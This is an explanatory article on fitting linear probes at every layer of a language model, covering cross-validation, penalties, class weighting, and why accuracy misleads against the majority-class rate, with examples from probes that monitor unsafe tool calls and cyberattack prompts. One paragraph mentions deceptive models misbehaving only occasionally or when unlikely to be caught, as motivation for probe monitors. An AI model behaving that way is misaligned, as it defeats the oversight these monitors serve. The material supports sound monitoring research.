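# Linear probes at every layer: testing accuracy curves on imbalanced data against the majority-class rate and shuffled labels

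## What a layer-by-layer probe curve is meant to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a language model's internal activity while the model stays fixed. The label may describe the input, such as whether it is a request for help with a cyberattack, or something the model is about to do, such as whether it will refuse. Language models process text in a stack of layers, and in a layer sweep, researchers fit the same kind of probe separately at each one. Plotting the probes' scores against depth gives a curve that is common in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings.

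A high point on the accuracy curve suggests that the label is present in the model at that layer, and a rise suggests that the model computes the label over successive layers. Either conclusion can be wrong, especially when one of the two labels is rare, because a probe can then score high by always predicting the common one.

### Layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. This lookup is called the embedding. The transformer, the design nearly all current language models use, then passes the vectors through its layers in order. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received instead of replacing it,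 so the vector has the same number of entries at every layer. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studies several models, including Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. For each question, Kazei stores the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, once at the embedding and once after each layer. For Qwen3-1.7B, this makes 29 vectors per question. The last token is a common choice because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. At the embedding, the last token's vector depends on that token alone, and the layers then add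 any information about the rest of the prompt.

### The probe and where it came from

A linear probe turns an activation into one number, a weighted sum plus a constant:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b

Here a₁ to a_d are the d numbers in the activation, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is the constant. The probe predicts "positive" if the score s is above zero and "negative" if it is below. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the weights and constant that make these probabilities fit the training labels best. Geometrically, the probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classifies each vector by the side it falls on.

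Researchers deliberately use linear probes even though a more flexible classifier would often score higher. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors the model's own confidence misses, gives the standard reason: a nonlinear classifier can succeed by learning a complicated boundary that corresponds to no interpretable direction in the model. When a linear probe succeeds on new examples, a single weighted sum of the activations was enough to separate the classes, so its accuracy depends more on the activations and less on the probe than a nonlinear classifier's would.

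The practice goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, the probes' error on unseen images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases along the way. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's critical review of the method, traces the idea in language research to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

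Probes are now used in products as well as in research. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Probes are attractive because they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes its activations anyway. Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double that cost.

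Much of the current interest is in rare behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, expect examples of misaligned behaviour to be scarce, either because training has removed most of it or because a deceptive model misbehaves only occasionally or when it is unlikely to be caught. They therefore trained probes on as few as 1 to 10 positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones, with spam and dishonest answers standing in for misaligned behaviour. They probed one layer per model and left a sweep over layers to future work, since nobody knows in advance which layer best represents a given concept.

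A tool call is a structured request that a language model sends to outside software. A call with a plausible but wrong value can pass the usual automatic checks. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 750 tasks each and fitted a probe at every fifth layer to tell wrong calls from right ones. They dropped models that were 80% accurate or less, so wrong calls were the minority for every remaining model, at fewer than 150 each. The probes did best in the middle to late layers.

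In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of Qwen3.5-9B on 2,560 responses to find the one at which unsafe tool calls are most predictable. Only two of the responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family of related scenarios. Bonás and colleagues warn that this makes the choice of layer unreliable.

### Scoring on examples the probe has not seen

The running example is an invented dataset of 500 prompts. The 60 prompts (12%) after which the model does something unwanted, such as making a faulty tool call, are labeled positive, and the other 440 are labeled negative. The model has 32 layers, and its activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer sweep fits one probe at the embedding and one at each layer, for a total of 33 probes, each with 4,096 weights and a constant.

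Of the 500 prompts, 400 (48 positive, 352 negative) are training data, used to fit the probe's weights. The other 100 (12 positive, 88 negative) are held-out data, used only to score the fitted probe.

This division matters more for probes than for many other classifiers because each activation contains so many numbers. Getting all 400 training prompts right amounts to solving 400 equations with 4,097 unknowns. Unless the activations line up in some special way, a solution exists for any set of labels, including labels assigned by coin toss, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence of a real signal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) makes the same point about a sweep over Llama-3.3-70B with 8,192 numbers per activation and only 100 prompts, where the probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is a real signal.

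A single split, though, scores the probe on only part of the data, which is a problem when positives are few. Yeats and colleagues held out 30% of their 750 examples per model, which left fewer than 45 errors to score on. The common remedy is cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into, say, five "folds", trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been scored. Each example is then scored once, by a probe that never trained on it. The stratified version keeps the proportion of positives roughly equal across folds. With the 400 training prompts of the running example, each fold would hold 80 prompts, of which 9 or 10 are positive. *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Kazei, and Jalal-Kamali all use stratified cross-validation with five folds.

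A good held-out score also means more when the held-out examples don't closely resemble the training examples. Kramár and colleagues allow no prompt to appear in more than one of their training, validation and test sets (the validation set is used to choose settings), and they draw the test sets from different kinds of traffic than the training set.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of prompts that the probe labels correctly. Every prompt counts equally, so when one label is much more common than the other (class imbalance), the more common class dominates the score. In the held-out part of the running example, the 88 negatives together count about seven times as much as the 12 positives.

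Suppose a probe at one of the 33 depths labels 86 of the 100 held-out prompts correctly, an accuracy of 0.86. Belinkov imagines a probing experiment with a score of 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" Answering that requires a baseline. The first baseline to consider is the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always answering with the more common label.

### Five claims that a curve may have to support

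Even a score that passes every comparison can support claims of very different strength. Papers do not always make clear which of these they intend:

1. The label is readable at some layer.
2. The label is readable at this particular layer.
3. The label becomes more readable with depth.
4. The model computed the label.
5. The model uses the label.

To show that a label is readable at some layer, a researcher needs only one layer where the probe does better than it would on uninformative activations. This is often enough for a monitoring system. The result can still be wrong, because the best of 33 scores is more likely to look good by chance than a single score is.

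A claim about a particular layer needs more support, because neighbouring layers tend to score similarly and the highest score may be due to luck. Kazei sets a good example by listing, with each peak, the layers whose scores lie within one standard deviation of it. For one label, whether the model answers obscure questions correctly, those layers make up nearly the whole network, so Kazei does not treat the peak as evidence about depth.

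The shape of the curve shows whether a label becomes more readable with depth, and that shape varies. Alain and Bengio found almost unbroken improvement, but their networks were trained to predict the same labels as the probes, and that training pushes the last layer to make those labels linearly separable. Language models aren't trained to do this for most labels a researcher might choose. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), the AUROC (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) of probes for harmful behaviour peaks around layers 32 to 48 and then declines slightly, while that of probes for the models' assessments of themselves is above 0.9 from layer 8 onward and barely changes after that. Kazei found several shapes within one small model. The probe for whether a question concerns events after the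 model's training data ends levels off early, the probe for correct answers peaks in the middle, and the probe that separates refusals from wrong answers improves all the way to the last layer.

A rise in accuracy from one layer to the next can reflect a better format, but not added information about the input. Alain and Bengio argue this from the data processing inequality. If Y depends only on X, and Z only on Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A later layer can therefore hold no more information about the input than an earlier one. Similarly, the raw bytes of a lion photograph contain everything the picture does, but a person can spot the lion quickly only in the picture.

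In a language model, the inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together, but a probe usually takes only one of them as input. If a single word early in the prompt determines the label, probe accuracy at the last token can rise across layers merely because attention has copied information about that word to that position.

The claim that the model computed the label therefore needs separate support. Probe accuracy can improve with depth even without training. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to an untrained network for handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. The prompt may also reveal the label. Jalal-Kamali used activations from Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether the model would answer a prompt with a clarifying question, and the probe at the best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87 (the average of its accuracies on each class,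 where chance is 0.5). The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses. Much of the signal was evidently in the prompts, some of which are ambiguous and invite a question. Jalal-Kamali argues that ambiguity does not explain the remaining 14 points, but concedes that part of the gap may come from the larger model representing the same prompts in more detail.

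A probe can pick up information that plays no part in producing the model's output, so high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the label. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

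## How to fit a probe at every layer

A layer sweep requires running the language model only once per prompt. The researcher saves the activations at every layer, then fits a small classifier to each layer's saved vectors.

### Saving the activations

The researcher first chooses which token to read. For a label about what the model will do next, the usual choice is the last token of the prompt. Kazei warns against reading later tokens for this purpose. The model takes its own output as input, so activations at those tokens mix what it represented before writing with what it has already written.

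The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the activations over many tokens. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) averages over the tokens of a reply to detect whether it is unsafe. This is reasonable for judging a finished reply, but it can't show what the model was about to do.

Neither mean pooling nor using the last token is better everywhere. Poliakov and Shvai (2026), in *Probe, Don't Prompt*, trained probes to recognise which news outlets a question refers to. The outlet's name nearly always appears word for word in the question, and mean pooling did better than the last token in all four models. The research group EleutherAI found that mean pooling beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another.

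The choice between mean pooling and the last token can also change the shape of the curve. In the largest model that Poliakov and Shvai tested, the mean-pooled curve is nearly flat, while the last-token curve peaks early, falls through the middle layers and rises again only at the end. A probe can still read the information in the middle layers from the average over all tokens, but someone who plotted only the last-token curve might conclude that those layers had lost it.

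Both versions are therefore worth saving. In the running example, one vector per prompt and depth makes an array of 500 × 33 × 4,096, or about 68 million numbers, which take up 270 megabytes at four bytes each.

Mistakes in layer numbering are common. Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the embedding at index 0 and the first layer's output at index 1. Other code numbers the first layer 0. Bonás and colleagues do this, so the layer 18 they chose for one model would be index 19 in the library's list.

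Many models rescale the vector once more after the last layer (normalisation), and the library records the last entry in that list after this step. The last point on a curve may therefore describe a different kind of vector from the rest. When Kazei refitted a probe on the vector from before the rescaling, accuracy hardly changed (88.9% against 89.4%), but the new weights pointed in a substantially different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.49, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Using the rescaled vector by mistake does little harm to an accuracy curve, but it matters if the weights are used later.

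Researchers can use the embedding, at index 0, to check their indexing. Chat models usually wrap each prompt in a fixed template that ends in the same token. In most current models, the last-token vector at index 0 is then identical for all 500 prompts, so a probe fitted there can only give a constant answer. If the probe does better than a constant answer, the researcher has probably saved the wrong layer or token.

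### Standardising, and the loss

Some of the 4,096 numbers vary much more than others. Standardising puts them on one scale by subtracting each number's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both values must come from the training data alone, and the same values are then used for the held-out data. Using all the data would leak only a little information, since neither value depends on the labels, but the leak is easy to avoid. Standardising is common but optional. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating models of heart recordings, treats it as a setting to choose on validation data.

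Write xᵢ for the standardised vector of prompt i, and yᵢ for its label, 1 if positive and 0 if negative. As before, the probe's score is sᵢ = w·xᵢ + b and its probability is pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ)). Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

J(w, b) = ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓᵢ

ℓᵢ = −[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

ℓᵢ is the log loss for one prompt. If the probe gives a positive prompt a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. cᵢ is the weight for the prompt's class, which equals 1 unless the researcher chooses otherwise. The L2 penalty, ‖w‖², is the sum of the squared weights, and it discourages large weights. C sets the balance between the loss and the penalty, with a smaller C making the penalty stronger. The usual software does not penalize b.

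### Why the probe needs a penalty

The earlier count of equations and unknowns assumed that the activations do not line up in some special way. The precise form of that assumption is called general position: no two points coincide, no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. For n such points in d dimensions, Cover's function-counting theorem gives the number of ways to label them that a flat boundary can separate:

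2 × [B(n−1, 0) + B(n−1, 1) + … + B(n−1, d)]

Here B(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n−1. When n is at most d + 1, the sum equals 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. In the running example n is 400 and d is 4,096, so the sum counts every labelling, including the real and shuffled ones.

Fitting without a penalty also fails when some w and b classify every training prompt correctly. Doubling w and b moves every predicted probability closer to the right answer and lowers the log loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. The loss therefore has no minimum, so the weights grow for as long as the software runs and the result depends on when it stops. Adding the penalty gives the problem a single best solution.

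The L2 penalty does not make training accuracy informative. A rough calculation shows how little the common default, C = 1, restrains the fit. If the standardised activations were pure noise, weights with ‖w‖² of about 0.4 could give all 400 prompts a score of 2 on the correct side of zero, and the penalty would be about 0.2. Memorising the labels this way would cut the total log loss to about 51, from about 147 for a probe that always answers with the base rate of 12%. The penalty would have to be nearly 500 times stronger to cancel that reduction. Real activations are less spread out than noise, so the figures will differ, but a default penalty can easily allow complete memorisation.

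### Three ways to restrain the fit

A stronger penalty is the simplest remedy. At the minimum of the loss, the weights satisfy

w = C · Σᵢ cᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

so every training vector contributes in proportion to how far the probe's probability is from its label. As C shrinks, so do the weights, and with equal class weights every pᵢ approaches the base rate π, which is 0.12 here. The sum then becomes

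w ≈ C · n · π(1 − π) · (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the positive and negative prompts. Under a very strong penalty, then, logistic regression points from one class average to the other. Under a weak one, it bends toward whatever boundary fits the individual training prompts. Choosing C means choosing a place between the two.

By the same equation, the weights are always a combination of the training vectors, and 400 centred vectors span at most 399 dimensions. Rotating the data into those dimensions before fitting therefore gives exactly the same probe with much less computation.

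The researcher can also reduce the number of inputs to the probe with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Only the top few directions are kept. Kazei keeps 16, which leaves the probe with 16 weights and a constant. A flat boundary in 16 dimensions can separate fewer than one in 10³³ of the ways to assign 48 positive labels among 400 prompts. Perfect training accuracy would therefore be evidence of a pattern, but only held-out scores show whether the pattern extends to new prompts.

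PCA ignores the labels, so it may discard the direction that separates the classes. This is more likely when one class is rare. If a fraction π of examples are positive and the class averages are a distance δ apart, the difference between them contributes π(1 − π)δ² to the variance in that direction. This is 0.25δ² for balanced classes but only 0.11δ² when 12% are positive. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes in its analysis of imbalance that π(1 − π) is 25 times smaller at 1% positive than for balanced classes.

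Kazei's checks are mostly reassuring on this point. Peak accuracies stayed within five percentage points of each other as the number of components went from 4 to 64. The 16 components largely missed one direction that strongly affects whether the model opens with a refusal, but mixing that direction back into the probe did not improve its ranking of refusals above wrong answers. Refusals made up 27% of that dataset, so the result may not hold for much rarer classes.

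The third remedy is to skip the optimisation and use the difference of class means directly, which leaves no penalty to choose. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes w = μ₊ − μ₋, scaled to length one, and places the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. That paper trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. On imbalanced data, the halfway threshold doesn't adjust for which class is more common, so it tends to find more of the rare class but also produce more false alarms.

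The difference of means also ignores how the activations vary within each class. If both classes spread out along the line between their averages, their scores overlap, and a tilted direction may separate them better. The classical correction is Fisher's direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where the covariance matrix Σ records how each pair of numbers varies together. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* points out that logistic regression recovers Fisher's direction up to scale when the classes are balanced and have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance.

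In Kazei's data, the difference of means between refusals and wrong answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the probe's direction. The difference of means included differences in subject matter, such as questions about current events, that the probe's direction mostly excluded. But excluding them requires an estimate of the covariance, and that estimate is poor when there are few examples. Jalal-Kamali fitted directions on two separate halves of 100 prompts. The difference of means was similar in the two halves (0.82), while a penalised regression gave quite different directions (0.29) and separated new prompts no better on average.

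With 48 positive training prompts, the running example is closer to Jalal-Kamali's situation than to one where a flexible fit helps. A strong penalty, a few components and the difference of means are all defensible. Logistic regression with a range of penalties has the advantage that choosing the penalty from the data can move the probe toward the difference of means when a more complex fit doesn't help.

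### Folds, and choosing the penalty

Five-fold cross-validation can score all 500 prompts in the running example. The 100 held-out prompts serve as the first fold, and each fold has 12 positive and 88 negative prompts.

Stratification guarantees the 12 positives in each fold. Under purely random assignment, the number of positives per fold would vary with a standard deviation of about 3, and a fold with only 7 would not be unusual. With rarer classes, a fold may have none at all. One of Bakker and Louizos's test sets contained no unsafe replies, so its AUROC was undefined and they had to drop it from the average. Prompts that are variants of one another should also go into the same fold, as Bonás and colleagues do with translations and repeated responses.

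The researcher should draw the folds once and use them at every layer, so that each layer's probe has the same training and test prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, so if each layer had its own split, part of the difference between neighbouring points on the curve would come from the split. Kazei also uses the same folds for the prompt-feature baselines, which are classifiers given only the question or facts about it.

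If the researcher tries five values of C and reports the one with the best held-out score, the held-out data has helped to fit the probe. Poliakov and Shvai chose their layer and decision threshold on the same scores they reported, and they acknowledge that this slightly inflates their results. They had 2,556 questions, and the effect can be larger with 12 positives per fold.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by splitting each training part again. The researcher divides the 400 training prompts into five inner folds of 80 and compares the values of C on these folds, without using the 100 held-out prompts. The comparison should use AUROC or balanced accuracy, since plain accuracy could be highest with a penalty so strong that the probe predicts "negative" for every prompt.

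### The sweep, step by step

For the running example, the whole procedure is:

1. Run the model once on each of the 500 prompts. Save the last-token activation at the embedding and after each of the 32 layers.
2. Divide the prompts into five stratified outer folds of 100. Divide each training part of 400 into five stratified inner folds of 80. Save these assignments and use them at every depth.
3. Choose the values of C to try, for example 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, before looking at any results.
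4. For one depth and one outer fold, take each value of C in turn. For each inner fold, compute the means and standard deviations on the other 320 training prompts, standardise, fit the probe on those 320, and score it on the remaining 80.
5. Keep the value of C with the best average inner score. Recompute the means and standard deviations on all 400 training prompts and refit the probe on them.
6. Apply the probe to the 100 held-out prompts. Save the score sᵢ for each prompt as well as the predicted label, because AUROC and any later change of threshold need the scores.
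7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every outer fold and every depth. Average the five fold scores at each depth and plot the averages.

Each combination of depth and outer fold takes 25 inner fits and one final fit, so 33 depths and five folds take 4,290 fits. If the researcher adds PCA, it should be fitted on training data only, along with the standardising in steps 4 and 5.

The list does not include choosing the best layer. Picking the layer with the highest accuracy on the finished curve is selection on held-out data, just as picking C that way would be, and it needs a separate correction.

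### What class weighting changes

With 352 negative and 48 positive training prompts, the negatives contribute most of the log loss, so many researchers weight the classes. The common "balanced" setting, which Poliakov and Shvai use, gives each positive a weight of n/(2n₊) and each negative a weight of n/(2n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes and n is their sum. In the running example, the weights are 400/96 = 4.17 and 400/704 = 0.57. A mistake on a positive prompt then adds about seven times as much to the loss as the same mistake on a negative one, and the two classes have equal total weight.

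Weighting mainly affects the threshold. If the logistic formula describes the data well and there are plenty of examples, weighting leaves w unchanged and raises the constant b by log(352/48), or about 2. If the unweighted probe gives a prompt a probability of 0.12, the weighted probe gives it 0.5. The weighted probe predicts "positive" much more often, but it ranks the prompts in the same order, so its AUROC is the same. Lowering the unweighted probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.12 would produce the same predictions. The weighted probabilities also don't match the real frequency of positives. Poliakov and Shvai found that their weighted probes worked best with thresholds of 0.70 to 0.80, which undoes part of the weighting.

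Real samples are small, so class weights can also change the probe's direction, but the two extremes of the penalty suggest that they won't change it much. Under a very strong penalty, the weighted and unweighted probes both point along the difference of class means. Under a very weak one, the probe classifies every training prompt correctly, so weighting mistakes more heavily has little effect.

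*Real Eyes Realize Faster* (2026) also found that weighting the classes made little difference. It used linear probes to classify activities and scenes in video from head-mounted cameras, and weighting changed F1, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01 on average. Bakker and Louizos probed language models without weighting the classes, although no more than about 12% of any model's replies were unsafe. Their probes on ordinary activations still reached an average AUROC of 0.965 on one set of prompts and 0.886 on another.

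A similar shift appears when the training data itself has too many positives. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) fine-tuned a language model to decide when an assistant should join a conversation, which it should do in about 13% of cases. When the training data had a higher share of these cases than real use, the model made worse decisions, but its AUROC was essentially unchanged.

Class weights also cannot make up for missing examples, as *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) warns. The rarest of its five classes had 17 training examples, and the balanced setting weighted each of them about 150 times as heavily as an example of the most common class. The probe then depends heavily on those 17 examples, however unusual they are. For a layer sweep, the safer default is to leave the classes unweighted, judge the ranking by AUROC, and set the threshold on the inner folds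 if the application needs one.

### Two pipelines from 2026

Kazei and Jalal-Kamali both read the last prompt token and use logistic regression, but they guard against overfitting in different ways.

| | Kazei | Jalal-Kamali |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Examples | 784 questions | 100 prompts, 42 of them positive |
| Depths | Embedding and all 28 layers | Every fourth of 80 layers |
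| Input to the probe | 16 principal components of 2,048 standardised numbers | All 8,192 numbers |
| Penalty | Fixed at C = 1 | Set by nested cross-validation |
| Folds for scoring | Five, stratified | Five, stratified |
| Main score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |

Kazei's pipeline has almost nothing to tune. It needs 29 × 5 = 145 fits per label, and each fold has about 37 training questions per probe parameter. Its weakness is that it assumes 16 components contain the information needed to predict the label. Jalal-Kamali doesn't assume this, but chooses a penalty for 8,192 weights using only 80 training prompts in each fold, so the choice will be noisy. Probing every fourth layer saves computation on a very large model and loses little if neighbouring layers score alike, but the curve then can't show exactly which layer a rise begins at, only a four-layer range.

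For the running example, the procedure above follows Jalal-Kamali on the penalty and Kazei on probing every layer. Repeating it with 16 components and a fixed C is a quick check. If the curve drops sharply, the label probably lies along a direction in which the activations vary little, or the original fit depended on quirks of a few training prompts. The researcher should choose which version to report before seeing the curves.

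Compute may decide which version to use, because a comparison with shuffled labels repeats the entire procedure for every shuffle. With 200 shuffles per layer, as Jalal-Kamali used, the nested version takes 858,000 fits and the fixed version takes 33,000.

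## Why raw accuracy misleads when one class is rare

Of the 100 held-out prompts, 12 are positive, so labeling every prompt negative gets 88 right. The probe that gets 86 right is less accurate than this baseline, but it may have found half of the positives, while the baseline finds none.

### Accuracy as a weighted average of two recalls

The probe's yes-or-no predictions divide the held-out prompts into four groups. True positives (TP) are positive prompts that the probe labels positive, and false negatives (FN) are positive prompts that it labels negative. True negatives (TN) are negative prompts that it labels negative, and false positives (FP), or false alarms, are negative prompts that it labels positive. A confusion matrix is a table of the four counts.

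The recall of a class is the share of its examples that the probe labels correctly:

R₊ = TP / n₊ and R₋ = TN / n₋

With the class sizes n₊ and n₋ now counted on the held-out prompts, and π = n₊/n again the share of positives (the prevalence),

accuracy = (TP + TN) / n = π · R₊ + (1 − π) · R₋

In the running example, accuracy is 0.12 · R₊ + 0.88 · R₋, where R₊ and R₋ are the recalls on the positive and negative classes. Going from finding no positives to finding all 12 raises accuracy by only 12 percentage points, and 12 false alarms among the 88 negatives cancel that gain.

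A probe that always answers "negative" has R₊ = 0 and R₋ = 1, so its accuracy is 0.88. This is the majority-class rate, the larger of π and 1 − π. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, call it the "no-information error rate", although it is an accuracy. They add that several ordinary methods also favor the larger class when the data is imbalanced. A logistic probe with a very strong penalty does this, so a sweep with such probes would produce a flat accuracy curve at 0.88.

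The majority-class rate has to be computed from the labels for each model and set of examples. When Bonás and colleagues gave three models the same validation scenarios, unsafe tool calls were the minority for two of them, but for Llama-3.1-8B they outnumbered the other labeled responses by 1,715 to 826. Always answering "unsafe" was therefore right 67.49% of the time for that model, compared with 73.39% for the probe.

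### What it takes to beat the constant answer

Suppose that positives are the minority. The constant answer gets all n₋ negatives right, and n₋ = TN + FP, so

accuracy − majority-class rate = (TP + TN)/n − (TN + FP)/n = (TP − FP)/n

Always answering "negative" gets every negative prompt right, including the ones the probe gets right, so the probe's true negatives cancel when the two accuracies are compared. The probe beats this constant answer only if it has more true positives than false alarms, which means that more than half of the prompts it flags must be positive. On 100 held-out prompts, an accuracy of 0.90 looks high on a plot that starts at 0.5, but if the constant answer scores 0.88, the probe gets only two more prompts right.

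Dividing by the class sizes turns the condition into one about rates. If F = FP/n₋ is the share of negatives that the probe wrongly flags, it needs

R₊ / F > (1 − π) / π

To beat the majority-class rate when classes are balanced, a probe only has to flag a larger share of the positives than of the negatives. When 12% of examples are positive, that share has to be more than 7.3 times as large, and when 1% are positive, more than 99 times as large.

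The probe with an accuracy of 0.86 could have produced these counts:

| | Labeled positive | Labeled negative |
|---|---|---|
| 12 positive prompts | 6 | 6 |
| 88 negative prompts | 8 | 80 |

The probe flagged 14 prompts, of which 6 were true positives and 8 were false alarms, so its accuracy is 2 points below the majority-class rate. But 14 prompts picked at random would include only 1.7 positives on average. The probe's recalls are 0.50 and 0.91, which give a balanced accuracy of 0.70. Always giving the same answer would score 0.5. These figures are uncertain because there are only 12 positives, but they suggest a signal, which accuracy below the majority-class rate does not rule out.

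Bonás and colleagues report a real case with far more data. Their probe for unsafe tool calls in Ministral-3-8B had an accuracy of 83.21%, below the majority-class rate of 87.57%, but a balanced accuracy of 85.29%. These figures imply recalls of about 0.88 for unsafe responses and 0.83 for the rest, so the probe caught roughly 280 of the 318 unsafe responses and raised about 390 false alarms. They trained it with class weights, so it was not optimised for accuracy.

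Even a probe tuned for accuracy can miss a real signal. Suppose the activations at some layer divide the held-out prompts into two groups of 50, with a 20% risk of the unwanted behaviour in one group and 4% in the other. The overall rate is still 12%. The risk differs fivefold, but "negative" is the more likely answer in both groups, so the probe would get its highest accuracy, 0.88, by answering "negative" every time. A probe that flagged the whole riskier group would find 10 of the 12 positives and have a balanced accuracy of 0.69, but its accuracy would be only 0.58.

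Class imbalance can distort the shape of an accuracy curve as well as its height. If a label becomes gradually more readable with depth, an unweighted probe's accuracy can stay at the majority-class rate for many layers and begin to climb only where some predicted probabilities for the rare class pass 0.5. Someone reading the curve would then think the signal starts at a later layer than it does. Mendi and Bent, whose data is similarly imbalanced, warn that accuracy can make activations look less informative than they are. They use AUROC as their main probe score and balanced accuracy as a secondary one.

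### Other scores and their chance levels

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, (R₊ + R₋)/2. Any constant answer has one recall of 1 and one of 0, so it scores 0.5. Random guessing also scores 0.5 on average, because a guesser that flags each prompt with probability q has expected recalls of q and 1 − q. If the recalls stay the same, making one class rarer doesn't change the score, but changing the threshold can. In the two-group case above, an unweighted probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 despite the fivefold difference in risk.

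A high balanced accuracy can also hide many false alarms. Bonás and colleagues report 96.91% for Qwen3.5-9B on 2,560 responses, only two of which were unsafe. Balanced accuracy averages the recall on each class, so those two responses determine half of the score. The probe must have flagged both, since missing one would have capped the score at 75%. Its accuracy of 93.83% then implies 158 false alarms, so about one in 80 flagged responses was unsafe.

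AUROC needs no threshold. On a given set of prompts, it is computed as

AUROC = (pairs where the positive scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / (n₊ · n₋)

The held-out part of the running example has 12 × 88 = 1,056 pairs of one positive and one negative prompt. If the positive scores higher in 866 of them, the AUROC is 0.82. A probe that gives every prompt the same score ties every pair and gets 0.5, and random scores get 0.5 on average. Adding more negatives of the same kind does not change the expected AUROC.

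A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still be unusable. Suppose there are 10 positives and 990 negatives, and 50 of the negatives score above every positive while the other 940 score below every positive. The AUROC is 0.95, but anyone working down the list from the top would read 50 false alarms before reaching the first positive. At any threshold, at most one flag in six would be correct.

Chicco and Jurman describe AUROC as sensitive to class imbalance and recommend giving more weight to the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. For random scores, that area is about equal to the prevalence, 0.12 in the running example. Their advice suits a monitor whose users must handle the false alarms. AUROC is better for testing whether a layer contains the label, because its chance level is 0.5 for every dataset.

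Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are really positive, TP/(TP + FP). The example probe has a precision of 6/14, or 0.43. Always answering "positive" gives 0.12, the prevalence, and so does random flagging on average. Precision is undefined for a probe that flags nothing, because the formula becomes 0/0. It also depends heavily on prevalence. With the same recall on each class, the example probe would have a precision of 0.85 on balanced data and 0.05 on data that is 1% positive. A probe can easily reach a precision of 1 by flagging a single prompt correctly, even though it misses the other 11 positives.

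F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the positive class, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

The harmonic mean is low whenever precision or recall is low, so the single lucky flag gets an F1 of only 0.15. The example probe gets 0.46. Always answering "negative" gives 0, always answering "positive" gives 2π/(1 + π), or 0.21, and a fair coin gives about 0.19. F1 therefore has no fixed chance level, and it changes with both prevalence and threshold.

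The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so the score depends on which class the researcher calls positive. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* points out that swapping the positive and negative classes can turn a high F1 into a low one without any change to the data or predictions. In the running example, always predicting the majority class gives an F1 of 0 if the unwanted behaviour is the positive class and 0.94 if its absence is the positive class.

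Some researchers average the F1 scores of the two classes (macro-F1). The result doesn't depend on which class is called positive, but the constant answer still gets 0.47 in the running example. In Mendi and Bent's tests of whole language models, GPT-4o was asked to decide directly when to join a conversation. It missed every moment when it should have spoken and still had a macro-F1 of 0.462. GPT-5.1 caught 69% of those moments but scored only 0.436, because it also spoke at 47% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the same error rates, reverses the order, with 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5.1.

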